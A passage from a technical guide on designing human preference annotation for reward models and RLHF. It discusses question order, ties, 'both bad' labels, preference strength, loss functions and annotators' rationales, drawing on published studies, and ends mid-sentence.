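Designers who want both an overall judgment and specific ones have to decide which to ask for first, because answering questions about details could change how an annotator judges the whole. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) put the overall judgment first in a study of computer-generated speech in ten Indian languages. More than 1,900 listeners made over 120,000 comparisons of recordings from seven systems. In each comparison, a listener heard two recordings of the same sentence and chose between them. The program locked that choice before showing six questions, on intelligibility, expressiveness, voice quality, liveliness, background noise and hallucinations (skipped words or unintended sounds).

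The researchers then trained a classifier on some languages to predict the overall choice from the six specific answers. On five other languages, it was right 86.1% of the time, ranging from 83.6% to 91.0% by language. Expressiveness and intelligibility influenced its predictions the most. Noise and hallucinations influenced them the least, probably because most of the systems already did well on both.

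The similar accuracy across languages suggests that listeners in different language groups combined the qualities similarly. This is some evidence against the problem with "helpful" described above. A team working with text could run the same test by training the classifier on one group of annotators and checking whether it predicts another group's choices.

The lock protects only the overall choice, though. A listener who has just committed to one recording may rate it higher on all six qualities to stay consistent, which would make the overall choice look more predictable than it is. A team could measure this by asking a random subset of annotators the specific questions first, or by having different people answer them.

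### How wording, training and display change the labels

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether they could change people's judgments of the same paths in a simple delivery game. Participants learned the rules and then compared pairs of a vehicle's short paths across a grid. In one version of the rules, each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the destination adds 50.

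There are two sensible ways to compare such paths. Suppose one path has three moves away from the destination and picks up a coin, for a total of −2, while the other has three moves towards it, for −3. The path with the coin has the better *partial return*, the points collected so far. The direct path has the lower *regret*, which measures how far the moves fell short of the best possible ones, because the detour will lose more points than the coin added.

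The researchers tried to move people towards one standard or the other, then compared how well each standard predicted those people's answers with how well it predicted a control group's.

| What the researchers changed | Target standard | Participants (changed / control) | Did answers move towards the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the figure for each path | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes |
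| | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate the figure | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, then tested in another | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | No |
| Changed only the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, by a small amount |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, but not significantly |

Showing people a figure beside each path shifted their preferences towards it, even though nobody had told them to use it. In the test of question wording, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" and the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a later version of the game that involved chance, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They intended it to draw attention to each path's expected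 result, but the only significant change was towards regret, a standard they had not been aiming for.

The groups were small, and a grid game is very different from comparing two written answers. The researchers note that the difference between these standards mostly disappears when a model gives a single response, so the results apply more directly to long conversations and many-step tasks. The last question's unexpected effect is still a good reason to pilot a new wording, since a team can't tell from reading a question how annotators will answer it.

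The way text responses are displayed also affects annotators' choices. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that uses GPT-4 to split two responses into short claims. It shows less relevant claims in lighter grey and draws links between similar claims in the two responses. In a test, 160 people each judged five comparisons with this interface and five with an ordinary one. Their choices matched the labels in HH-RLHF 66.3% of the time with the claims and 61.6% without, a difference of about 38 of the 800 judgments made with each interface. The difference rose to 6.4 percentage points when the researchers left out participants who were completely certain of their answers. Judgments took 18 seconds longer on average with the claims.

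Shi and colleagues describe agreement with the HH-RLHF labels as accuracy, but those labels also came from crowdworkers and contain mistakes. The study used only ten comparisons, all with longer responses of similar length that required no expert knowledge. A follow-up with 36 people tested which features helped. Their judgments matched the labels 66.7% of the time with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and about 63% without the shading. Each version received only 108 judgments, so one percentage point is about one judgment, and the follow-up provides little evidence about which feature was responsible.

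Splitting a response into claims also hides some of its qualities. The researchers say the interface is unsuitable for judging tone, style or coherence, and one participant warned that people might stop reading the text as a whole. GPT-4's choice of what to emphasise could also introduce bias. The interface seems most useful for long factual answers, as long as annotators can still read the original text, as they could in this study.

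### Revising guidelines without mixing labels

No team will think of every difficult case in advance, so guidelines have to change during a project. Labels from before and after a change may then follow different rules. If the team adds the exception for dangerous errors, an old judgment of the ibuprofen pair may favour Response 1 and a new one Response 2. Averaging them would make the two responses look almost equally good, even though each annotator correctly followed the instructions they had at the time.

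The guideline version stored with each judgment separates the two. Since wording and display can change answers, the version should cover everything the annotator saw: the guidelines and examples, the question, the question order and the screen layout. A short log can record what changed, why, and which comparison prompted the change.

The person who edits a rule is badly placed to tell whether the edit only clarifies the rule or changes it, but a small experiment can help. Suppose the team picks 200 old comparisons that the new exception might affect and has the original annotators judge them again, a random half under version 3 and the rest under version 4. If 12% of answers change under version 3 and 30% under version 4, the 12% is ordinary inconsistency and the new rule accounts for roughly 18 percentage points, give or take 11. Without the version 3 group, the team would have attributed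 the whole 30% to the new rule. With only 100 comparisons in each half, the experiment could easily miss an effect of less than about 10 points.

The sample should come from comparisons that the rule might affect, because a random sample can hide a serious change. An exception for dangerous errors might apply to 1% of the comparisons and reverse the preference in nearly all of that 1%, which would barely show in the overall rate.

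If the experiment shows a real change, the team can keep the old labels for comparisons that the new rule doesn't touch and collect new judgments for the rest. The judgments being replaced stay in the record but are no longer used to form training pairs. Test labels should follow the same version of the rule as the training labels, or a reward model that has correctly learned the new rule will score lower for applying it.

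It also helps to introduce a new version between batches, and not at the same time as a new language model or a new group of annotators. If several of these change at once, the team can't tell which one affected the labels. In descriptive projects, the team should avoid changing the question at all because, as in a survey, they can't tell whether opinions have changed if the wording has changed too. When a change is unavoidable, the team can randomly assign half the annotators to each wording for a while and measure the difference in their labels.

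## Answer options: forced choice, ties and strength

Guidelines explain what makes one response better, but annotators can only report what the buttons allow. If they have to pick one of the two responses, the design is a forced choice. These are the main options:

| Option | What the annotator reports | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way choice | One response is better | Make a training pair |
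| Graded strength | One response is better, and by how much | Make a training pair and give it a weight |
| Tie | The responses are equally good | Train the model to score them alike, or drop the comparison |
| Both good | Both are acceptable and neither stands out | Treat it as a tie, and look for harder prompts |
| Both bad | Neither is acceptable | Get new responses |
| Cannot judge | The annotator lacks the knowledge to decide | Ask someone else |

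### Ties, indecision and invalid responses

Suppose the only buttons are "Response 1", "Response 2" and "Tie". An annotator might click "Tie" in three very different situations:

- **A true tie.** The prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", and the responses are "red" and "green".
- **Indecision.** The responses explain a tax rule differently, and the annotator doesn't know which is right. One may be much better than the other.
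- **Two invalid responses.** Both give the wrong time in Singapore, as in the example from the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines.

A reward model should give "red" and "green" similar scores. The tax question should go to someone who knows tax law, and the Singapore question needs new responses. If the team stores all three as ties, it can't separate them later without new judgments.

HelpSteer2-Preference let annotators skip comparisons they could not judge. Under 10% of comparisons had fewer than three usable judgments because of skips and "neither valid" answers. Storing a reason with each skip is useful because a cluster of skipped medical prompts would show that the team needs annotators with medical training.

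The rainbow example comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to RewardBench. Its Ties subset has 102 prompts with several correct answers each. A reward model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct scores. If "red" scores 5, "green" 4 and "brown" 1, the model passes both tests. If "brown" scores 3.5, the model passes only the first, because green's score is closer to brown's than to red's.

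### Leaving ties out

Wang and colleagues offered no tie option for HelpSteer2-Preference, to keep annotators from staying neutral and to make them look more closely at small differences. Six of the seven options each combine one of the three strength levels below with a preference for one of the two responses.

| Score | Option | When annotators should choose it |
|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 | Slightly better | The responses are equal on instructions and correctness, and differ a little in clarity or formatting, or only in personal appeal |
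| −2 or 2 | Better | One is clearly better but the other is still appropriate, or one is flawed and the other fails completely |
| −3 or 3 | Much better | One is correct and the other isn't, one follows all instructions and the other doesn't, or they differ greatly in readability |
| −100 | Neither is valid | Neither follows the instructions or gives a correct answer |

The last option is only for serious failures. If both responses have flaws but neither has a critical error, annotators should still choose one. The guidelines illustrate "slightly better" with two correct explanations of photosynthesis, where the preferred one has better style and formatting and a few more facts.

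These levels describe visible differences, so they are easier to apply consistently than a scale of how strongly someone feels. An annotator who hates a cluttered layout should still choose "slightly better" if the difference is minor. Some cases remain hard to place. A correct response is "much better" than a wrong one, but a misleading response is only "better", so the annotator has to decide whether the preferred response is correct or misleading.

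Annotators may still see two responses as equal when they are forced to choose, and some said so in their written reasons. Only the three closest judgments count towards the label, and they create a training pair if all three favour the same response. If annotators who see no difference pick "slightly better" for a random response, the chance of creating a training pair is 25% with three annotators and 62.5% with four. With five it is 100%, because at least three of any five choices must match, and the three that count would look unanimous.

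Under the guidelines, annotators break ties by choosing the shorter response, or by personal judgment if the lengths are equal. This makes the answers less random, but it turns ties into a consistent preference for short responses. That may suit a team that wants to teach its model to be concise. For other teams, a tie option would be safer, or at least a flag for choices based only on the tie-breaker.

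Wang and colleagues kept the same seven options for HelpSteer3-Preference. Annotators could not report a tie in either dataset, so overall scores of 0 are averages of conflicting choices and should not be treated as examples of equally good responses.

### Allowing ties

MultiPref has a tie option. Zhang and colleagues explain that four annotators judge each comparison, and those who prefer one response say whether it is slightly or significantly better. Annotators don't have to invent a preference, but a tie is also the easiest answer for someone who doesn't want to read closely.

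*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this concern. In the study, 15 experts on Chinese painting compared pairs of paintings by choosing "A wins", "Tie" or "B wins". Individual tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and experts with higher rates tended to agree less with the consensus. The researchers suggest that excessive ties obscure real differences in quality.

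That is plausible, but the sample is small. Another explanation is that an expert who reports many ties gives less information about the order of the paintings, so a ranking based on those answers may be less precise even if every tie is honest. The study also had no group without a tie button, so it can't show whether a forced choice would have produced better labels. A high tie rate is a good reason to check an annotator's work, but not enough reason to reject it.

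Ties are common when people write their own prompts. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that 30–40% of the votes in three datasets from the site were ties. Rating systems usually treat a tie as evidence that two models are equally capable and move their ratings closer together. Skipping these updates improved predictions of later votes by 0.5–3.0% on average, depending on the rating system, even though the votes being predicted still included ties.

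To see what draws depend on, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for prompts with a difficulty of 0, and 1.35 times as likely for those with a subjectivity of 0. Whether the two models had similar ratings made almost no difference. The individual ties can still be correct, since a weak model and a strong one can give equally good answers when asked for the capital of France. But a team that finds too many ties should probably look for harder prompts before it removes the tie option. The study counts only wins, losses and draws, so it can't show whether draws between two good answers differ from draws between two bad ones.

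Collecting ties is also of little use if training ignores them. Zhang and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a public reward model, on comparisons that most MultiPref annotators had called ties. The model gave its higher-scored response an average 76% chance of being preferred, compared with 84% when a clear majority of annotators preferred one response and no one preferred the other. A model that recognised ties would average close to 50% on the tied comparisons.

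The usual Bradley-Terry formula has only two outcomes. Zhao and colleagues also use an extension by the statistician Roger Davidson that gives ties their own probability:

P(tie) = ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν)

Here d is the difference between the two scores, and ν controls how common ties are. If ν is 1, the probability of a tie is 33% when the scores are equal, 24% when they are 2 points apart and 12% when they are 4 points apart. Training on a tie therefore pulls the two scores together.

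### "Both bad" and rising standards

Annotators choose "tie" by comparing two responses with each other, but they choose "both bad" by comparing the responses with their own standard. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) give the rule that an annotator answers "both bad" when the larger of the two responses' perceived qualities, q(A) and q(B), is below r, the lowest quality the annotator accepts.

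Suppose A has a quality of 5 and B has 4. A person with a threshold of 4.5 chooses A. If the threshold later rises to 5.5, the same person answers "both bad", although A is still better by the same amount.

Chen and colleagues found this pattern in 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. To rule out changes in the models, they used only models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. In the fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The share of ties did not change, and the stronger model's share of the remaining votes was flat in 2024.

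The rise was 1.90 points a month among returning voters, whom the researchers followed by network address, so new visitors don't explain the whole change. Returning voters may have come to expect more or become better at noticing errors. Either way, a "both bad" label from early 2023 doesn't mean the same as one from mid-2024.

Chatbot Arena gives its visitors no guidelines, so judgments based on a written definition, like the one in HelpSteer2-Preference, may drift more slowly. The wrong times for Singapore will still be wrong next year, but what counts as "not helpful enough" is likely to change as annotators get used to better models. Teams can check for this by repeating the same set of comparisons in every batch. The shift seems to affect all models alike. When Chen and colleagues corrected each model's results using the monthly changes for other models, the average trend fell from 1.40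 to 0.19 points a month.

It is often clearer to ask annotators first which response is better, and then whether each one is acceptable. If standards rise, the acceptability labels change but the preferences remain usable. The acceptability labels also give more detail than a "both bad" option, because they show when only one response is acceptable.

### Comparing two responses or rating each one

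A developer could avoid these options by having annotators rate each response separately and ranking the responses by rating. The main drawback is that a rating scale can miss small differences. This seemed to happen in HelpSteer2, where annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of equally rated pairs. Some of those preferences may come from the tie-breaker in favour of shorter responses, so the figure could overstate how often ratings miss a difference.

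Preference strength otherwise matched the difference in helpfulness scores well. The scores differed by 3 or 4 points in 93.4% of pairs with a strong preference, and by one point in 58.0% of pairs with a slight preference.

It is less clear that comparisons produce better agreement. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a graduate computer science course annotate 720 items from HH-RLHF in both formats. They rated single responses from 1 to 5 and, in a separate session, compared pairs of responses by choosing A, B or neither and saying how large the difference was. Two people judged each item. Weighted kappa is a version of kappa that gives more weight to large disagreements.

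| Measure | Separate ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa, numerical scores | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Weighted kappa, preferred response | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Same preference | 54% | 59% |
| Opposite preferences | 14% | 19% |

Annotators reported no preference in 20% of the direct comparisons. Neither format was clearly more reliable. When the same person judged an item in both formats, the two preferences matched exactly in 60% of cases and were opposite in 12%. Most items that caused strong disagreement in one format did not do so in the other.

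The painting experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Zhao and colleagues had them rate 150 paintings from 1 to 5 and then compare pairs of the same paintings. Kendall's W, which measures how similar several rankings are on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings. Each expert's ranking was based on 612 pairs for the comparisons but only 50 paintings for the ratings, so the difference in W alone doesn't show that a single comparison is more reliable than a single rating. But when the researchers converted the ratings into choices on the same pairs, agreement was still higher for the comparisons, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.373 against 0.306.

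One likely reason is that people use rating scales differently. The experts' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, even though they had all seen reference paintings for each score. It may also have helped that the comparisons came later, when the experts already knew the paintings.

The studies differ in several ways that could explain their results. The painting experts had detailed criteria for five separate qualities, whereas Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" open to personal interpretation. Comparing responses side by side can't resolve a disagreement about what quality means.

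Comparisons took the painting experts about 108 hours in total, and ratings took 7. This difference matters for larger sets of responses, because nine ratings could replace the 36 comparisons between nine responses. It hardly applies when each prompt has two responses, which need either one comparison or two ratings.

Direct comparisons were better than ratings for DPO, as they were for training reward models. When Wang and colleagues used DPO on pairs made from HelpSteer2 ratings, the model scored 47.7 on Arena Hard, against 52.8 with direct preferences. Both scores were below the starting model's 55.7, so the result is better evidence about which data to use than about whether the training is worthwhile. Combining ratings and preferences worked best for reward models. One trained on ratings first and preferences second scored 93.7 on RewardBench, against 93.0 for one trained only on helpfulness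 ratings and 92.7 for the best one trained only on preferences.

### Margin and scaled losses

Two variants of the Bradley-Terry loss include preference strength as a number m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If d is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, the losses are:

- **Basic:** −log sigmoid(d)
- **Margin:** −log sigmoid(d − m)
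- **Scaled:** −m × log sigmoid(d)

The margin loss subtracts the strength from the score gap, so the model has to score the responses further apart to get the same loss. The scaled loss multiplies the basic loss by the strength, so a "much better" pair counts as if it were included three times.

Suppose an annotator marked the chosen response as much better (strength 3), and the reward model scores it 1 point higher than the other (gap 1). The basic loss is −log sigmoid(1) = 0.31. The margin loss is −log sigmoid(1 − 3) = 2.13, and the scaled loss is 3 × 0.31 = 0.94. The table shows a few other cases.

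| Score gap | Strength | Basic loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −3 | 1 | 3.05 | 4.02 | 3.05 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

How strongly a loss corrects the model depends on its slope, not its value. With a gap of 1 and a strength of 3, the slope is 0.88 for the margin loss and 0.81 for the scaled loss, so the two correct the model about equally strongly. This weakens Wang and colleagues' concern that a high margin loss on a correct prediction could push the model away from it.

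The margin loss and the scaled loss differ more in the other cases. When the model has the order wrong by 3 points, the slope of the margin loss is close to 1 for both slight and strong preferences, while the slope of the scaled loss is 0.95 for a slight preference and 2.86 for a strong one. When the model has the order right by 3 points and the strength is 3, the margin loss still has a slope of 0.5, against 0.14 for the scaled loss. The margin loss therefore uses strength mostly to widen gaps that are already correct, and the scaled loss uses it mostly to put more weight on serious mistakes.

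Wang and colleagues expect the scaled loss to tolerate labelling errors better, because people make more mistakes on slight preferences, which carry less weight. This is reasonable for close decisions, but the weighting doesn't help if someone reads the scale backwards, because a reversed "much better" label gets three times the weight of a reversed "slightly better" one.

In Wang and colleagues' 2024 comparison, reward models trained from scratch scored 91.5 on RewardBench with the basic loss, 91.5 with the margin loss and 92.7 with the scaled loss. When the models started from one trained on ratings, they scored 93.7 with the scaled loss and 92.7 with the basic loss. But Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to choose the best version of each model, which makes small differences less convincing.

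These results are now mainly of historical interest. By 2025, the best models exceeded 95% on RewardBench, and Wang and colleagues considered it too saturated and too affected by artefacts to compare strong models. For HelpSteer3-Preference, they kept the scaled loss but evaluated it on other benchmarks. RewardBench 2 is less saturated. The highest overall score reported in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is 85.1, for a method that needs no human preference labels.

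### When to collect preference strength

Strength can reveal something about responses that nobody compared directly. If an annotator strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, then B is probably better than C. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use this idea to train reward models. Their method ranks comparisons by strength and trains the model to produce larger score gaps for the stronger preferences. They tested several measures of strength on MultiPref:

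- **Stated strength**, ranked separately for each annotator, raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 percentage points over the basic loss, which was not statistically significant.
- **Agreement** between the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points, and matched the basic loss with about 30% fewer training pairs.
- **Response time** performed poorly, perhaps because annotators spent part of the time on other questions and written reasons.

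If several people judge every comparison anyway, their agreement seems to measure the strength of a preference better than the strength they state. With only one judgment per comparison, there is no agreement to measure, so stated strength is the obvious alternative. MultiPref's scale has only two levels, so the result may underestimate how well a more detailed scale would work. But more levels also give annotators more room to differ. For example, annotators from one HelpSteer3-Preference vendor chose "slightly better" more often than those from another.

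The training method also matters. Wang and colleagues adapted the three losses to DPO as well, and the resulting models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, differences well within the margin of error of almost 3 points. On this evidence, a team that plans to use DPO has little reason to expect much from strength labels.

Strength is still useful for checking the data. Scores of −1 and 1 from two annotators suggest a close call, while −3 and 3 suggest that one of them missed an error or understood the prompt differently. A two-way choice would record both cases as the same disagreement. Since annotators have already read both responses, this information is usually worth an extra click, as long as the guidelines define each level with an example.

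## Written reasons for a choice

Preference strength shows how much better an annotator found a response, but not why. One person may choose a recipe because its quantities are right, and another because it is short. Teams collect rationales, the annotators' recorded reasons, to tell such cases apart. They use these rationales to check annotators' work, learn what people value and, increasingly, train models.

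### Five ways to record a reason

| Format | Cost per judgment | What a team can compute | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | One or two minutes of typing | Which topics come up, after cleaning | Many reasons are vague, and wording differs between annotators |
| Fixed tags | A few clicks | How often each fault occurs, and whether annotators agree on it | The real reason isn't on the list |
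| Marked passages | A few seconds per passage | Where the errors are, and how far annotators' marks overlap | A missing warning leaves nothing to mark |
| Scores by criterion | One click per criterion and response | How much each criterion counts towards the overall choice | A good overall impression raises every score |
| Critique of each response | Several minutes of typing | The faults of each response on its own | It may not reveal which fault decided the choice |

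The annotation project behind HelpSteer3-Preference used all of these except marked passages. Under Wang and colleagues' published guidelines, annotators rate each response on five criteria and tick which of 12 faults it has, such as missing key information. They then write 50–250 words about each response without mentioning the other, and 10–50 words about their preference. Each of the three to five annotators therefore writes 110–550 words in total.

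Few projects can afford this. Tags plus one short sentence are a good compromise for most, because the tags are easy to count and the sentence can capture what they miss. If annotators often tick "other", the list of tags needs revising.

### A good rationale and a useless one

The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines include the earlier example of four ways to increase oxygen, lettered in lower case from D. These are two invented rationales for preferring Response 1:

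- **Good:** Response 2 uses capital letters, but the prompt asked for lower case. It also recommends exercise, which consumes oxygen.
- **Useless:** Response 1 is much better because it is more accurate and follows the instructions more closely.

Both rationales support the right choice, but the useless one would fit thousands of other pairs, even though it names the two most important criteria in the guidelines. A reviewer would have to judge the responses again to check it, but can check the good one in seconds. A simple test is to shuffle ten rationales and ask a colleague to match them to their pairs.

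A reason can be specific and still be bad. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. (This Alibaba team is not the one that made the HelpSteer datasets.) Human experts preferred response B because response A never named the product and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's model o3-mini also chose B, but the reasons it gave were the emoji and a heading that described the ads as under 100 characters. It hadn't counted the characters. Its reasons were specific to the pair, yet they missed all four points on the experts' list.

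### From free text to usable data

For HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators typed into an empty box with little guidance, except that they should call the responses "@Response 1" and "@Response 2". Wang and colleagues then brought the text into a standard form:

1. **Split the text.** A program divided each rationale into sentences.
2. **Find the preference statement**, a sentence such as "@Response 1 is better than @Response 2". It came only in the first sentence of 57.6% of rationales, only in the last sentence of 7.3%, and in both in 27.5%. If there were two, the team deleted the second.
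3. **Remove introductory words** such as "Overall" or "Therefore" from the statement.
4. **Keep the rest as the elaboration.**
5. **Discard rationales without a preference statement.** These were the remaining 7.6%.

Suppose an annotator wrote, "@Response 1 is better because it gives a schedule. A beginner can follow it. Overall, @Response 1 is better." The first sentence becomes the statement, the second becomes the elaboration, and the third is removed. A statement can include a reason as well as a verdict, and 46.8% of the statements contain the word "because".

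The last step removed roughly 2,000 rationales and left 24,698. Some of those removed listed strengths and weaknesses without comparing the responses, some compared only one quality, and some described the responses as equally good, which the buttons did not let annotators report. Wang and colleagues considered having a language model rewrite these texts, or adding a statement based on the stored score, but judged the risk of invented or contradictory text too high.

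That is reasonable for training data, but it removes some of the best evidence of ties. A team should keep the original text in the judgments table and flag it as unsuitable for training.

The researchers also made a smaller set with one rationale per comparison, chosen at random from those by annotators whose score equalled the overall score. It has 6,618 rationales, fewer than the 7,118 preference pairs in the whole dataset, including the validation set. One likely reason is that sometimes no annotator's score matched the overall score. For example, scores of 1, 1 and 3 have a mean of 1.67, which rounds to 2.

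HelpSteer3-Preference avoided most of this cleaning by setting rules in advance. Annotators had to begin with a fixed sentence stating which response was better and by how much. They wrote one or two sentences in total and avoided links, lists, vague claims and phrases like "I think that". The average length fell from 483 characters to 215. At 200 characters a minute, this saves about 1.3 minutes of typing per rationale, or about 550 hours for 24,698 rationales.

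Wang and colleagues counted how many rationales in each dataset contained words associated with five qualities:

| Words about | HelpSteer2-Preference (483 characters) | HelpSteer3-Preference (215 characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 67.7% | 49.4% |
| Coherence | 66.5% | 49.5% |
| Length and detail | 46.5% | 31.2% |
| Helpfulness | 39.2% | 16.5% |
| Complexity | 17.1% | 9.2% |

The rationales became 55% shorter, but the share that mentioned correctness fell by only 27%. Mentions of helpfulness fell by 58%, though many of those words, such as "useful", give little information about a response. The shorter format seems to keep more of the main reasons than of the minor ones. The datasets also differ in their prompts and annotators, so length may not explain all of these changes.

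The fixed opening sentence takes up almost 50 of the 215 characters and only repeats the score. A program could add it later, but asking annotators to write it helps catch errors. If the sentence contradicts the score, the annotator probably misread the scale.

### Do rationales reveal why people chose?

Psychologists have doubted for decades that people can accurately report the reasons for their choices. In a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. They talked about differences between the stockings instead.

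In later experiments on "choice blindness", researchers secretly swapped what people had chosen. When Petter Johansson and colleagues did this with photographs of faces, participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for choosing a face they had actually rejected.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same with preference data. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some of their choices, they saw a page with one response, described as the one they had selected, and explained why it was better. In four cases per person, the page showed the response they had *not* selected. These were the 200 rationales:

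| Content of the rationale | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Described the response the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too general to match either response | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant chose an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then showed a response claiming that Lucifer *is* a planet, and the participant praised that response as specific and accurate.

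Wu emphasises that people missed 91% of the swaps. For anyone who wants to use rationales, the 21% who gave specific reasons for a choice they had not made are more worrying. The 34.5% who described details of a response no longer on the screen are more encouraging, because they must have remembered something from their original comparison. Among the undetected swaps with specific rationales, 62% of the rationales matched the original choice.

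Professional annotators might do better. Many participants probably had weak preferences or paid little attention, since their choices agreed with the HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, which is close to guessing. Annotation tools also often keep both responses on the screen. The exact shares of the four categories are uncertain because language models sorted the rationales, with some human checking.

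There is also evidence that people can explain their choices accurately. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies in which people chose between options with several attributes and then described how they had decided. The researchers used computational models to infer the actual process from the choices. Participants' accuracy varied considerably but was often high, and it was higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

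These findings are compatible. People may know how they weighed attributes they deliberately compared but not notice the effect of position. When an annotator writes that a response got a date wrong, that error probably did affect the choice. But the order of the responses may have affected many choices even if no rationale mentions it.

### Why few mentions of style don't mean little influence

Wang and colleagues had a language model check the HelpSteer2-Preference rationales for 24 factors. Stylistic factors, such as being friendly, engaging or persuasive, appeared in 5.9% of the rationales. Sycophantic ones, such as agreeing with the user's beliefs or copying the user's writing style, appeared in 1.4%. Wang and colleagues took these low rates as a sign that their instructions to focus on substance had worked.

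The figures show what annotators wrote about, which may differ from what influenced them. Friendliness wasn't one of the criteria, so an annotator who gave it as a reason would have been admitting that they ignored the guidelines. An annotator can also be charmed by a friendly response and sincerely describe it as clearer.

Suppose a team collects 1,000 pairs in which the responses are equally good but one is friendlier. If annotators choose the friendlier response 600 times, rather than the 500 expected by chance, its tone changed the outcome in about 100 cases. At the rate found in HelpSteer2-Preference (1.4%), they might mention friendliness in only 14 rationales. Counting mentions would then make the effect look about seven times smaller than it is.

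Written reasons can also mention qualities that did not affect the choice. For example, an annotator may choose a response because it is correct and then add that it is polite, which still counts as a mention of politeness.

The percentages also depend on the counting method. In the 2024 paper, a word list found mentions of correctness in 12.9% of HelpSteer2-Preference rationales, and a language model found them in 61.4%. The 2025 paper reports 67.7% for a word list applied to the same dataset. Low percentages for style are therefore hard to interpret even as counts of what people wrote. To measure what influenced the choices, a team has to analyse the choices themselves, as statistical tests for length and style bias do.

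### Writing the reason before or after choosing

Annotators who have to write their reason before choosing must first find a concrete difference, which should prevent some careless answers. Wu suggests having people state their criteria before they choose.

Asking annotators to write a reason before they choose can bias them toward differences that are easy to put into words. It is much easier to write that a sonnet has 13 lines than to explain why it is dull, so an annotator may choose a dull poem of the right length over a moving one that is a line short.

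Choosing before writing reasons keeps the judgment closer to a user's immediate reaction. In their speech study, Anand and colleagues locked the overall choice partly to prevent rationalisation, though the lock doesn't prevent it in the answers to later questions.

If annotators are supposed to apply written guidelines, it makes sense for them to write their reasons before choosing, because the guidelines already determine which reasons count. If the team wants annotators' own opinions, the annotators should choose first.

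A third option is to have annotators choose, write a reason with both responses in view, and then change their choice if they want to. The team should store both answers. If the second answers match those of experts more often than the first, writing reasons improves the labels and may be worth the effort.

Annotators don't have to explain every choice. A program could ask for a reason after a random 20% of choices, which would reduce the typing by four fifths. The request must come after the choice, so that annotators don't know in advance which choices they'll have to explain and still have a reason to read every pair carefully.

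### Do rationales improve training?

An early test gave a discouraging answer. Wang and colleagues trained a language model to read a prompt and two responses from HelpSteer2-Preference and to write a human rationale, with the preference statement at the end. They compared several versions on RewardBench:

| What the model learned to write | Overall | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Maths and code |
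|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaboration and statement | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| Statement only | 88.4 | 96.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 |
| Only the number of the better response | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |

The model performed best overall when trained only on the label. The researchers suggest that it inferred on its own why one response was better, and that this worked better than copying human explanations. They add that the dataset was small and the rationales were unstructured.

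The results are more mixed when broken down by category. Full rationales gave the best result on difficult chat, the category closest to what the annotators had judged. The overall score is the average of the four categories, and maths and code account for 1.5 points of the 1.9-point difference between full rationales and labels. HelpSteer2 contained no coding prompts, so its rationales are very unlikely to have taught the model how to check a program.

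Another likely problem is that the model learned to predict every word. A rationale of 483 characters has roughly 120 tokens, the short pieces of text a language model processes, and the choice may depend on only one of them, so most of the training went into imitating how annotators write. The model also had to produce the defence first and reach the verdict from it, although most annotators had stated their verdict before defending it.

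Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, avoided the first problem by keeping the label separate. They added a second term to the usual DPO loss:

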